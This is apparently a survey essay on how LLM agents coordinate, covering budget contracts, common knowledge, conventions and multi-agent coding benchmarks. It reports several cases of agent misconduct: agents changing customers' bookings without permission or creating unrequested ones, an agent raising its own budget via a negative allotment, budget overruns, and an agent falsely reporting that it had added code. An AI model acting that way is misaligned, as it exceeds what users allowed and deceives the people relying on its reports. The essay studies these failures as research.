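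With Haiku, the standard agent succeeded in 13 task runs where the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of them, the Concordat agent transferred the customer to a person after repeated refusals, while the standard agent made the change without permission. Sikaroudi then added instructions for the agent to explain that a "yes" is necessary and ask again. With these instructions and GPT-4.1, the Concordat agent transferred fewer customers than the standard agent did. Because the model and the instructions changed together, the test cannot separate their effects.

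The benchmark's own scoring missed most of the violations it could have caught. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change received full marks because the final booking was as expected. Other violations did damage. For example, when a customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights refused to confirm, the standard GPT-4.1 agent created a new booking that nobody had asked for.

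These tests involve one agent and one customer. Sikaroudi suggests a future extension that would use projection from a protocol for several agents and people. A combined system could use a workflow like ZipperGen's to specify who sends what to whom and Concordat's method to restrict each model to its part.

### Handing out work

A workflow assigns its roles in advance, whereas machines in the Contract Net protocol find their partners while they work, through announcements, bids and awards. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Reid Smith, 1980) calls the machine that hands out a task the manager and the machine that performs it the contractor. These roles apply only within a single contract, so a machine can hold both at once. For example, a contractor can split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of the new contracts.

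Smith demonstrated the protocol in a simulated network that tracks vehicles. Some machines have computing power but no sensors, and others have sensors but little computing power. A manager that needs signal data sends an announcement with its position, the conditions for bidding (having a sensor and being in the same area), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Sensor machines compare the announcements and bid to the nearest manager, because communication is more reliable over short distances. The manager then picks bidders that cover its area with a good mix of sensors. A contract needs the consent of both sides.

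The machines also need a common language for announcements and bids. Smith supplied a simple grammar and general words such as TASK, and users add terms from their own field, such as SENSOR.

### Handing out budgets

The Contract Net sets no limit on what a contractor may spend. *Agent Contracts* opens with a team of four research agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The contracts it proposes have seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and stopping conditions. An agent that delegates work writes the same kind of contract for each helper, and one rule connects the contracts.

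```
budget of helper 1 + ... + budget of helper k  ≤  budget of the parent
```

The rule applies separately to each resource, such as tokens (the units in which providers measure and bill a model's text), web searches or dollars. If helpers hire other helpers, the same rule applies at the next level, so delegation can't increase the total allotted. The parent typically reserves 10 to 15% for unexpected needs, and unspent budget returns to a common pool. Concordat splits budgets in a similar way. One early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by assigning a negative budget to a helper.

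A monitor can't fully enforce a token budget, because an agent learns how many tokens a model call used only after the call ends. The monitor can stop the next call, but not the one that exceeds the budget.

The paper reports four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In the first, pairs of agents worked on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and the other reviewing it. Each pair had at most 50,000 tokens and three rounds with a contract, and six rounds and no token limit without one. With the contract, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The drop in problems solved was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. Without a contract, the standard deviation of token use was about 73,000, more than twice the average, so a few sessions with very high use account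 for much of the difference in tokens. The reported spread under contract is so small that no session can have reached 50,000 tokens, so the savings must have come from the other limits and from telling the agents about their budget.

Only the second experiment tested the delegation rule. A researcher, an analyst and a reporter worked in sequence on 50 topics, with a total budget of 100,000 tokens. The agents' budgets never added up to more than the total, but in one trial an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. If the other two had used the remaining 60,000, the team would have used 116,000, and even a 15% reserve would not have covered the excess. The rule limits the budgets agents receive, so it limits the tokens they use only if each agent stays within its budget. Concordat reduces such overruns by capping the length of each response at the tokens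 that remain.

In the third experiment, a single agent attempted 50 logic puzzles under three kinds of contract. It solved 70% with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds, 76% with a little reasoning and 60 seconds, and 86% with more reasoning and 90 seconds. This shows that the agent solved more puzzles with more resources, but every agent had a contract, so the experiment doesn't test whether contracts help. In the fourth, a single agent had to write 24 urgent messages in a crisis. Under a contract with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds, it used 23% fewer tokens than without a contract, and the quality of the messages did not differ significantly. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

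## What agents can infer from shared context

Two agents with no contract and no way to exchange messages can still make matching choices. In the customer records example, suppose each agent must choose how to store the records before it sees the other's code. Both earn 10 points if they choose the same structure and nothing otherwise.

| | B uses a list | B uses a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A uses a list | 10 | 0 |
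| A uses a dictionary | 0 | 10 |

Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, meaning neither agent can do better if it alone changes its choice. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one pair to the other, so the agents need some other way to choose.

### Focal points and conventions

The idea of focal points comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people often solve such problems by choosing whatever stands out. In an example from Aharon and colleagues, two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they name the same one. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, yet people often settle on 1, 50 or 100. A dictionary might stand out in the same way, because the records have IDs and programmers usually look up such records by ID.

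Aharon and colleagues describe this with a salience function, which scores how strongly each equilibrium stands out to a player. If A scores the list highest but B scores the dictionary highest, the game has no single focal point, and both agents choose confidently but fail to coordinate. Neither agent can detect the mismatch from its own scores.

When agents face the same problem repeatedly, they can coordinate by repeating past choices. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analyzed conventions as regularities that people follow because they expect others to follow them and want to match, even though another regularity, such as driving on the other side of the road, would have worked as well. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) traces research on how artificial agents develop shared words back to this analysis. If two agents both know that their earlier projects all used dictionaries,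 each has reason to expect the other to use one again. Agents from different companies that meet for the first time have no such history, so they can only rely on habits from training.

### Recovering what a message leaves out

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how hearers learn more from a message than its words mean. They assume that the speaker is cooperating, which includes giving enough information, telling the truth and keeping to the point. When the literal meaning falls short of this, they look for a further meaning that fits the assumption, which Grice called an implicature. Suppose one agent asks whether the tests pass, and its partner replies, "The login tests do." A cooperative partner who knew that all the tests pass would have said so, so the first agent can infer that the others fail or that its partner hasn't run them. A program that checks a formal contract would get no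 information about the other tests from this reply.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested such inferences with a card game called Hint–Guess. One player shows a card from its own hand to indicate which card the other should pick, and both can see both hands. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 1B, and the hinter, who holds 1C and 2B, shows 1C. Both of the guesser's cards have a 1, but the hinter could have shown 2B to indicate 1B, so the guesser should pick 1A. Language models that chose each move as they played did about as well as people and used the same strategies. Models that had to write their strategy as a program beforehand did poorly. Their programs relied on arbitrary rules such as alphabetical order, and none used implicature.

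### Why messages cannot produce common knowledge

A written contract reduces the need for such inferences, but each party has to know that the other has accepted it. Halpern and Moses (1990) showed in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that this is harder than it seems. They distinguish levels of knowledge in a group.

```
E φ      everyone knows φ
E² φ     everyone knows that everyone knows φ
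C φ      E φ, E² φ, E³ φ and so on without end  (common knowledge)
```

The main example is the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. Neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger.

1. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so A will not attack yet.
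2. General B sends back an acknowledgment, which also arrives. A now knows that B has the plan. But B does not know that the acknowledgment arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it, so B will not attack.
3. A acknowledges the acknowledgment. Now A is the one who does not know whether the last message arrived.

Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but the sender of the last one cannot be sure it arrived. Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. If no messages are delivered, general B has not heard of the plan, so there is no joint attack. Suppose *k* messages are not enough but *k* + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. So *k* messages were enough, which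 contradicts the assumption.

Under the general theorem, agents communicating over an unreliable channel can gain common knowledge of a fact only if they would have gained it with no messages delivered. The same is true if every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long. However, members of a community can have common knowledge from the start, as licensed drivers do about the meaning of a red light. The counterpart for AI agents is information that their designers gave all of them before they started. Shared context can therefore provide common knowledge that agents could not gain by exchanging messages over such a channel.

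The result limits how agents can sign contracts. Suppose the flight agent and the hotel agent each want to be bound only if certain that the other is bound too. They can exchange signatures, receipts and receipts for receipts, but whoever sends the last message cannot know that it arrived. Halpern and Moses describe a similar problem in databases spread over several sites. The sites record a transaction at slightly different times, so their histories are briefly inconsistent.

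*A computer scientist looks at game theory* attributes the generals' failure to the fact that a coordinated attack requires common knowledge, which their messages cannot produce. Most contracts can work with less than common knowledge. If messages always arrive within a known time, the parties can ensure they act within a short interval of each other. If messages can get lost, the parties can still make it very likely that both act. They can also agree that the contract takes effect once a trusted third party has recorded both signatures. An agent is then bound even if it has not yet learned of the recording, though it may start work late. Both parties must already understand what recording the signatures does.

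### The gaps in every contract

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such contracts are routinely impossible, for people and for AI systems. Nobody can foresee every situation, and describing even the foreseeable ones takes too much work. Some facts that matter to the parties can't be verified in court. Parties also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

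In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on the boxes. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain the mover's behavior by implied terms, which law and custom add to the written ones. The mover might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. Both parties know this when they sign, so they can accept a contract with gaps.

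Adding a clause about vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that AI systems will have to consult norms outside their instructions, as people do.

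The robot in the vase example had no information about vases, whereas an agent built on a current language model would probably avoid one. But besides relying on each other's common sense, people expect penalties for bad conduct and a neutral process for settling disputes, and agents have few equivalents of these safeguards.

Defenders of formal contracts can reply that the parties can limit how much they rely on shared understanding. They can carefully define the few terms that matter most, have a program check the clauses that use them, and name a judge for the rest, like the expert who rates hotels in the travel contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves say that one reason to leave a contract incomplete is that a third party can fill in the gaps. The reply is convincing for the travel contract, because the family can test the judge before signing and has little else to dispute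 with the agency.

The reply is weaker when the problem involves something the contract never mentions. A clause can refer a dispute about a hotel's quality to the judge, but no clause would cover the broken vase. The contract would need a general right to raise unforeseen matters, and the judge would have to decide them using norms the parties had left out. The parties would still depend on shared understanding, but mainly the judge's, which is easier to examine than every agent's.

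Enforcing only the terms a program can check may also distort the work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about jobs with several tasks. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends more time on test preparation and less on creative thinking, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, an agent held to a strict budget clause might book a cheap but miserable trip. A contract with few terms therefore works best when those terms cover most of what the client cares about.

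### When agents do not have to wait for one another

Some joint work is safe even if no agent knows what the others have done so far. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains a theorem that identifies such work. The paper uses "coordination" more narrowly than usual, to mean the messages that machines need beyond those that share their data, typically to confirm that no more information is coming.

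Under the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program that runs on several machines can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Results are consistent if they don't depend on the order in which messages arrive. A program is monotonic if more input never makes it withdraw a conclusion.

```
if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)
```

Suppose several agents share a spending limit of 2000 EUR and add their charges to a shared record, never deleting any. An agent that has seen charges of 2050 EUR can conclude that the group has exceeded the limit, because no later entry can make this false. But an agent that has seen only 1600 EUR cannot conclude that the group can spend 300 more, since another agent's charge may not have reached it yet. The agents can therefore detect an overrun without waiting for one another, but they cannot prevent one. The rule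 from *Agent Contracts* that splits a budget among helpers avoids this problem, because each helper only has to compare its own spending with its share.

Programmers can often make a task monotonic by recording deletions as additions. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe Amazon's shopping cart, in which several servers each keep two growing sets, one of added items and one of removed items. All servers end up with the same two sets, whatever order the requests arrive in. Checking out still requires coordination, because a server may not have received the latest changes. A later design avoids that coordination by having the customer's browser send a list of all earlier changes with the checkout request, so that each server can wait until it has received them all.

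Meiklejohn (2026) applies the theorem to language models in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*. He discusses an experiment by Ou and colleagues in which agents planned trips using a shared notebook that they could add to but not edit. The notebook reduced errors from invented details by 18%. The notebook and another agent that directed the discussion together raised the share of acceptable plans to 25%, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. Meiklejohn argues that the theorem explains why the notebook needed no locks.

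This holds for the notebook's contents, but the theorem does not guarantee that the agents draw the same conclusions from them. A language model may answer differently if the same entries appear in a different order, and two entries may contradict each other. A more general version of the theorem, in *Complete CALM* (2026), guarantees only that a common state exists, not that the system reaches it.

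### How well language models match without messages

Aharon and colleagues gave language models 28 questions that other researchers had put to about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question was a choice between Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Participants had to pick an answer, guess a partner's answer, or try to match a partner who was trying to match them. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in different orders.

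The score is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options gives 5. The table compares people with models from two families, Llama and Qwen, each scored separately.

| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
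| Amsterdam | match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People matched each other much better when they tried to. The models improved only a little, because they already gave similar answers when they had no partner. Most of the models' success therefore seems to come from being alike, not from reasoning about a partner. When the researchers pooled models from different families, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

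In one question, the options were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People who tried to match mostly chose money and scored 4.33. The models mostly chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than when they picked without trying to match. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option, even though the order was random. In a list of years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number, whereas people guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000. Mixing people with GPT-oss-120B lowered the score on the Nottingham matching task by 0.87 compared with people alone.

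*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested whether models recognize when they have no convention to rely on. In its main game, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob must guess which it is. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees a total of 5 if Bob then names the animal he sees. She can also switch a light on or off without losing points, but the players have never agreed on what the light means. If Bob interprets it at random, guessing earns 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

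Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean the cat, but GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean the dog. Each called its own choice the usual or natural one. Some models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, correctly removed the wall. Newer models are not reliably better. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of nine games that each isolated one difficulty.

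The researchers then added a short statement of principles to the prompts, telling agents to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. With this statement, the models consistently removed the wall. Failure rates fell in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where agents could have built a convention as they played, the statement made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option.

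### Copies of one model and mixed teams

Copies of one model generally coordinate better than different models do. Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with itself in the game with the light because it always used the same convention. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams of three with teams made up of copies of the same models. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average. That gap is sizable because the benchmark is hard. One mixed team, for example, scored 8.6%, compared with 11.9% for its models when they played with copies of themselves. However, the mixed teams earned more of the benchmark's base reward.

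A model may still overestimate how well it knows its copies. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner in the game with the light was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from 75%. In the other cases, it always switched the light on, whether the animal was a cat or a dog. It acted as if it shared a convention with its copy, although no such convention existed.

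Brief messages can help agents cooperate more than similarity does. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested models on the stag hunt, a game in which hunting a stag pays best if the others join in but is risky for anyone who tries it alone. Models from the same family cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and every time with them, and their average payoff rose from 17.9 to 30. Coordinating without messages was hardest for four models from different families. Once they could communicate, they quickly adopted the word "stag" as a signal, and it appeared in over 70% of their cooperative messages.

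Copies also make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested models on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 all misread a teammate at the same time 1.66 times as often as expected from the model's accuracy and the difficulty of the cases. In a related test, copies of Opus jointly misread a teammate who had received a hint in 9.0% of cases, compared with 7.5% for four different Claude models reading the same transcript, even though the four were less accurate individually. A team of copies may therefore agree more easily but be worse at catching its own errors, as Bhardwaj and colleagues also found.

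Larger groups of models can develop conventions through repeated contact. In the naming game, agents meet in pairs, each proposes a name, and they earn a reward if the names match. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) recounts that Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that groups of language models settle on one name without central control and develop collective biases that single models do not show. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the models that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster than simple simulated agents, which needed a median of 2,076 interactions. Such conventions can be fragile. In one run, all 24 agents used the same name until six committed to a different one, and the whole group had switched 162 interactions later.

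*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) disputes the claim that such conventions emerge spontaneously, because the models may recognize the naming game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Two agents that only need a common name can coordinate either way, but the objection weakens the case for expecting agents to develop conventions for problems that nobody has written about.

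### Rules prepared in advance

Designers can also prepare agents to coordinate without exchanging messages. *Great Minds Think Alike*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a method for agents that share household tasks and each see only part of their surroundings. Before the agents start work, a language model scores how good their joint actions would be. The method uses these scores to find situations in which separate decisions would conflict or duplicate effort, such as two robots fetching the same cup. It turns these situations into plain-language rules and stores the rules. During the task, each agent looks up the rules that fit its situation and adds them to its prompt.

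On three benchmarks (VIKI, C-WAH and TDW-MAT), agents with these rules cooperated better than the baselines and took less time to run than agents that exchanged messages. The paper calls this "contextual tacit communication", but the agents rely on an explicit agreement, made up of written rules that came from a common source and were in place before the work began.

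## Experiments with agents that write software together

Software is convenient for experiments on coordination because researchers can test whether parts written by different agents work together. In one such experiment, Chacón Sartori measured how detailed a specification must be for two agents to write compatible code. The clash between the list and the dictionary comes from this experiment.

### How detail affects success

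The tasks were 51 Python classes. A class bundles data with the operations that use it, such as student records with operations for adding grades. Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half of each class's operations without seeing the other's code, and a program joined the halves. To make clashes likely, Chacón Sartori instructed one agent to store collections as lists and the other as dictionaries. For comparison, a single agent without such an instruction wrote the whole class. The table gives the average share of tests that the finished classes passed.

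| Content of the specification | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| short descriptions that do not name data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| only the names and inputs of the operations | 55.8% | 24.6% |

The full descriptions named the data structure, as in "add to the job_listings list", and both agents then used a list regardless of their instructions. When the description was only "Publish positions", each agent followed its own instruction, and their halves of the program were incompatible.

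Removing these names, which Chacón Sartori regards as the critical step, lowered the two agents' score by 6.5 percentage points, but removing the worked examples lowered it by 15.2. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the drops were 4.9 and 24.4 points. This is probably because an example shows the exact contents of a record, including its field names, while a sentence that mentions a dictionary does not specify them. The examples were in a format that a program can run, but the agents only read them, so they do not make the experiment a test of formality.

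### Hidden information and divided work

The single agent did about 30 points better at every level of detail. It also had the advantage of seeing the constructor, the code that creates the empty data structures, while the two agents had to write their own. Chacón Sartori separated this advantage from the effect of working alone in a further test with 50 classes, whose results are averaged here over the four levels of detail.

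| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the constructor lowered performance by 11 to 15 points, and dividing the work between two agents lowered it by 16 to 20. Chacón Sartori calls the second drop the "coordination cost". It remained even when both agents saw the same constructor and were told to keep it exactly as it was.

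This figure is hard to apply to other teams because the experiment never tried two agents without the opposing instructions. An agent told to store collections as lists and also to keep a constructor that creates a dictionary would probably make mistakes even if it worked alone, because its instructions contradict each other. The two agents also ran at a setting that makes a model's output more random. Chacón Sartori replies that agents in practice do carry different instructions, often left over from earlier projects. That justifies studying the problem, but two agents with the same instructions might lose much less.

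### Repairing the combined program

Chacón Sartori also tested whether a third agent could fix the resulting problems. For 53 classes, the two agents again worked from the least detailed specification, and a merging agent received both halves. In some runs it also got the full specification, a report of the conflicts between the halves, or both.

| What the merging agent also received | Tests passed |
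|---|---|
| nothing more | 52.7% |
| the conflict report | 52.7% |
| the full specification | 88.9% |
| both | 82.3% |

The reports came from a program that compared the two halves, and they were fairly accurate. In the main experiment, with the least detailed specifications, 29 of the 30 classes the program flagged passed fewer than half of their tests. But a report can show that one agent used a list and the other a dictionary without showing which one the class needs. For a class that manages student grades, the merging agent's code passed 14 of 31 tests without the report, 2 with it, and 30 with the full specification.

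Chacón Sartori concludes that a full specification is sufficient for recovery, but the merging agent could also see the whole class and could have ignored the two halves and started again. A single agent that wrote the class from the full specification scored 88.3%, so the two agents' work may have contributed nothing. The result supports detailed specifications, but it equally supports giving one agent all the information, as advocates of shared context recommend.

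When the halves were joined without a merging agent, the code passed no tests here, compared with 24.6% in the main experiment. In the published example, the class is called AssessmentSystem and its operation for adding a student takes a name, a grade and a major, but one agent wrote a class called Unknown whose operation takes a student ID and a name. These agents may have received even less than the names and inputs of the operations, which would make the repair look more impressive than it was.

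### Agents that can send messages

Chacón Sartori's agents could not talk to each other, unlike members of most real teams. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could exchange messages. The benchmark has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents each add a different feature to the same code. Each agent knows only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but can message the other in plain language at any time. A program then merges the copies, and the task succeeds only if the result passes the tests for both features.

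Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks. A single agent that built both features succeeded about twice as often. The pairs spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages but did no better than pairs that could not send any.

Messages did reduce merge conflicts, where both agents change the same lines in different ways. Pairs that exchanged a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents used messages to settle where each would edit, but often not what the code should do. In one run, two agents agreed to edit separate lines but never discussed which parameter values their code should use, and the merged program failed.

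The researchers also read through 50 failed runs to find the main cause of each.

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| an agent explained its plan, but its partner acted as if the plan did not exist | 42% |
| an agent did not do what it had promised | 32% |
| the agents failed to exchange necessary information, for example by leaving a question unanswered | 26% |

In one case of a broken promise, an agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not see the agent's copy of the code and had to trust the report. A program with access to both copies could have tested the promise immediately. Cases where an agent ignores its partner's plan are harder to address, because the agent already has the information it needs. A contract would help in those cases only if a program enforced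 it by rejecting code that conflicts with the partner's plan.

Khatua and colleagues recommend lightweight ways for agents to make commitments that others can verify, such as pasting a function's exact name and inputs into a message. They didn't test any of these methods, so the study shows how free conversation fails but not whether contracts would do better.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each additional agent added a feature, some decline was to be expected, because more features had to work at once. If features succeed independently of each other, a rate of 68.6% for two implies about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that larger groups had more trouble coordinating.

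### Newer models and other kinds of teams

The models in that study are now well behind the best. CooperBench (2026), published in May 2026 by the benchmark's own team, tested GPT-5.5 on the full set of tasks. It compared a single agent with two kinds of team. In one, two equal partners shared their code through Git, the standard tool for combining changes. In the other, a lead agent and a member shared a task list and a scratchpad for exchanging code, and the lead combined their work.

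| Organization | All tasks | Without flawed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| two equal partners with shared code | 51% | 59% |
| one agent | 56% | 66% |
| lead and member | 62% | 74% |

The right-hand column uses an audit reported in *Relic* by Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who judged 183 of the 652 tasks unfair because the hidden tests required something that the descriptions omitted, left open or contradicted. For instance, one description called an option "compress", but the tests used "compression". Another task asked for error handling, but its tests accepted only the exact words "Editing failed". Better coordination could not have revealed these requirements, so some failures in the original study were caused by faulty specifications. The auditors were evaluating their own system on the same benchmark, which gave them an interest in the outcome, but the three kinds of organization rank in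 the same order with and without the disputed tasks.

The table shows that newer pairs of agents have nearly caught up with single agents, and sharing code seems to have helped them more than the newer model did. The original pairs could only exchange messages, while the newer ones also shared code. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* includes a test of messages alone on 50 tasks. Pairs succeeded on 13 and a single agent on 24, almost the same ratio as with the older models. Pairs that could share code succeeded on 28. However, samples of 50 are noisy, and pairs with shared code still trailed the single agent on the full set.

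The same report removed one feature at a time from the team with a lead. The team succeeded on 31 of the 50 tasks with all its features, 15 without the scratchpad, and 20 without the task list. Both features let the agents see each other's work, so this is good evidence for shared context.

The team also had three typed commands, for making a request, answering one, and listing open requests. Without them, the team succeeded on 35 tasks instead of 31, but on the full set, removing them made almost no difference. In a follow-up, CooperBench (2026) attributed the small gain to the content of the agents' prompts, not to how the commands worked. A typed request has a fixed form, but its content is still free text. The result therefore counts against adding formal structure to messages for its own sake, but has little bearing on contracts that specify what the code must do.

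Much of the team's success depended on the lead. After the member finished, the lead spent about two minutes adding the member's code to its own and rerunning the tests. Like Chacón Sartori's merging agent, it ended up with both parts of the code. Dividing the work improved the results, but the team was slightly slower than a single agent.

Many of the remaining failures had no merge conflict. In a second set of runs with GPT-5.5, 22 of 50 tasks failed even though the two agents' changes merged without overlap. In some of these, both agents had written the same helper function in different ways. A program that only compares edited lines cannot detect such a clash, so finding it requires running the code.

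CooperBench is a hard case by design. In 91% of its tasks, the reference solutions for the two features change mostly the same files, so a sensible manager would give both features to one person. The results don't show how well agents coordinate when the work is easy to divide.

### Agreeing on the wrong behavior

Agents can also fail by agreeing too easily. UT Austin's slides *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity* describe an exercise in which six agents each wrote the same component from a vague specification. Two ran on Claude Haiku, two on Claude Sonnet, one on Claude Opus and one on GPT-5.5.

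The component was a rate limiter, which restricts how heavily each client can use a service. Each client has a balance of tokens that refills over time, up to a fixed capacity. Each request uses some tokens. If the client has enough, the limiter allows the request and subtracts them. Otherwise it denies the request. The agents received a short description like this one and a typed signature.

```
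allow(key: Key, now: Seconds, cost: Tokens) -> Decision

Decision:  allowed, retry_after, remaining
```

The signature specifies the type of each input and the contents of the answer: whether the request is allowed, when to try again, and how many tokens remain. It does not specify whether a request can require a zero or negative number of tokens, or what happens if it requires more than the capacity. All six programs then processed the same 22 events.

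| Request | What the six programs did | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| cost 0 | six allowed it | reject it as invalid |
| cost −1 | five allowed it, and in four the balance rose above capacity | reject it as invalid |
| cost 10, capacity 5 | five gave a time to try again | deny it permanently |

The limiter accepted a request for −1 tokens because it treated −1 like any other number, and subtracting −1 adds a token to the balance. The oversized request shows how such a mistake can spread to other code. If the balance is 5 and refills by one token per second, the limiter returns a wait time of five seconds. But the balance can never exceed 5, so the request will fail every time. If another agent writes a scheduler that relies on this wait time, the two programs will fit together without conflict, but the scheduler will keep retrying a request that cannot succeed.

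Some of the intended behavior is a matter of policy. For example, the designers wanted to reject requests with a cost of zero, but allowing them is reasonable, and the agents had no way of knowing what the designers wanted. The slides therefore recommend that an agent list the doubtful cases before it writes any code, and that a person decide those that affect users. For the rate limiter, this produced three rules: reject costs of zero or less, never retry a request that exceeds the capacity, and handle simultaneous requests in the order they were called.

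Programs can enforce these rules. A stricter type for costs rejects any number that is not positive, and a separate "never retry" result replaces the misleading time. A test runs the limiter together with the scheduler and confirms that an oversized request does not enter the queue. The original signature was also formal, but its types were too broad to express what the designers wanted and allowed almost any behavior.

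This was a teaching exercise with one small component, and the slides report no second round in which the six agents worked from the improved rules. Each agent also built the whole limiter alone, so the exercise measured how similar their guesses were rather than how well they worked together. It still complements Chacón Sartori's experiment, in which agents with opposing instructions needed a detailed specification to agree. The six agents here had similar habits and agreed without one, but they needed it to get the behavior right.

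### Does checking add anything to prose?

None of these experiments compared a prose specification with a checkable one that contained the same information. Several studies from the second half of 2026 come closer to this comparison.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) gave single agents formal specifications for repairs to existing software. With a correct specification, the share of problems they solved rose from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the formal language. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but agents given only this hint scored 6.9 points lower on average than those given the full specification. Formal specifications that the agents wrote themselves did not help, which suggests that getting the specification right was harder than writing code to match it. The supplied specifications also told the agents things they would otherwise have had to guess,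 so this improvement too may be due to explicitness.

In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested contracts between agents. In their system, a leader divides a project among three workers, who cannot send free-form messages. Each worker records the interface of its part in a contract, which lists the names that other parts may use, along with their inputs and return values.

1. It generates placeholders from the contract, so that other workers can write code that uses the part before it exists.
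2. When the worker submits the finished code, a program compares it with the contract and rejects mismatches.
3. If a worker changes a contract, everyone who depends on the changed names has to read the new version before they can finish.

The share of tests passed was 28.2% higher, in relative terms, than for a team that had the same plan and division of work but used free-form messages, and 10.6% higher than for a single agent. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, so weak models cannot explain the free-form team's poor results.

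Besides using contracts, the system stored what each worker had learned about the code and showed it to others when they opened the relevant file, which is a form of shared context. Xue and colleagues compared the whole system with free-form messages, so it is unknown how much of the gains came from the contracts. A third kind of team, in which workers could not see each other's unfinished code and a manager merged and tested the results, came within 8.5% of the full system. The contract check also examines the code without running it, so it can detect a missing function or a wrong number of inputs, but it would accept a rate limiter that returns a useless retry time.

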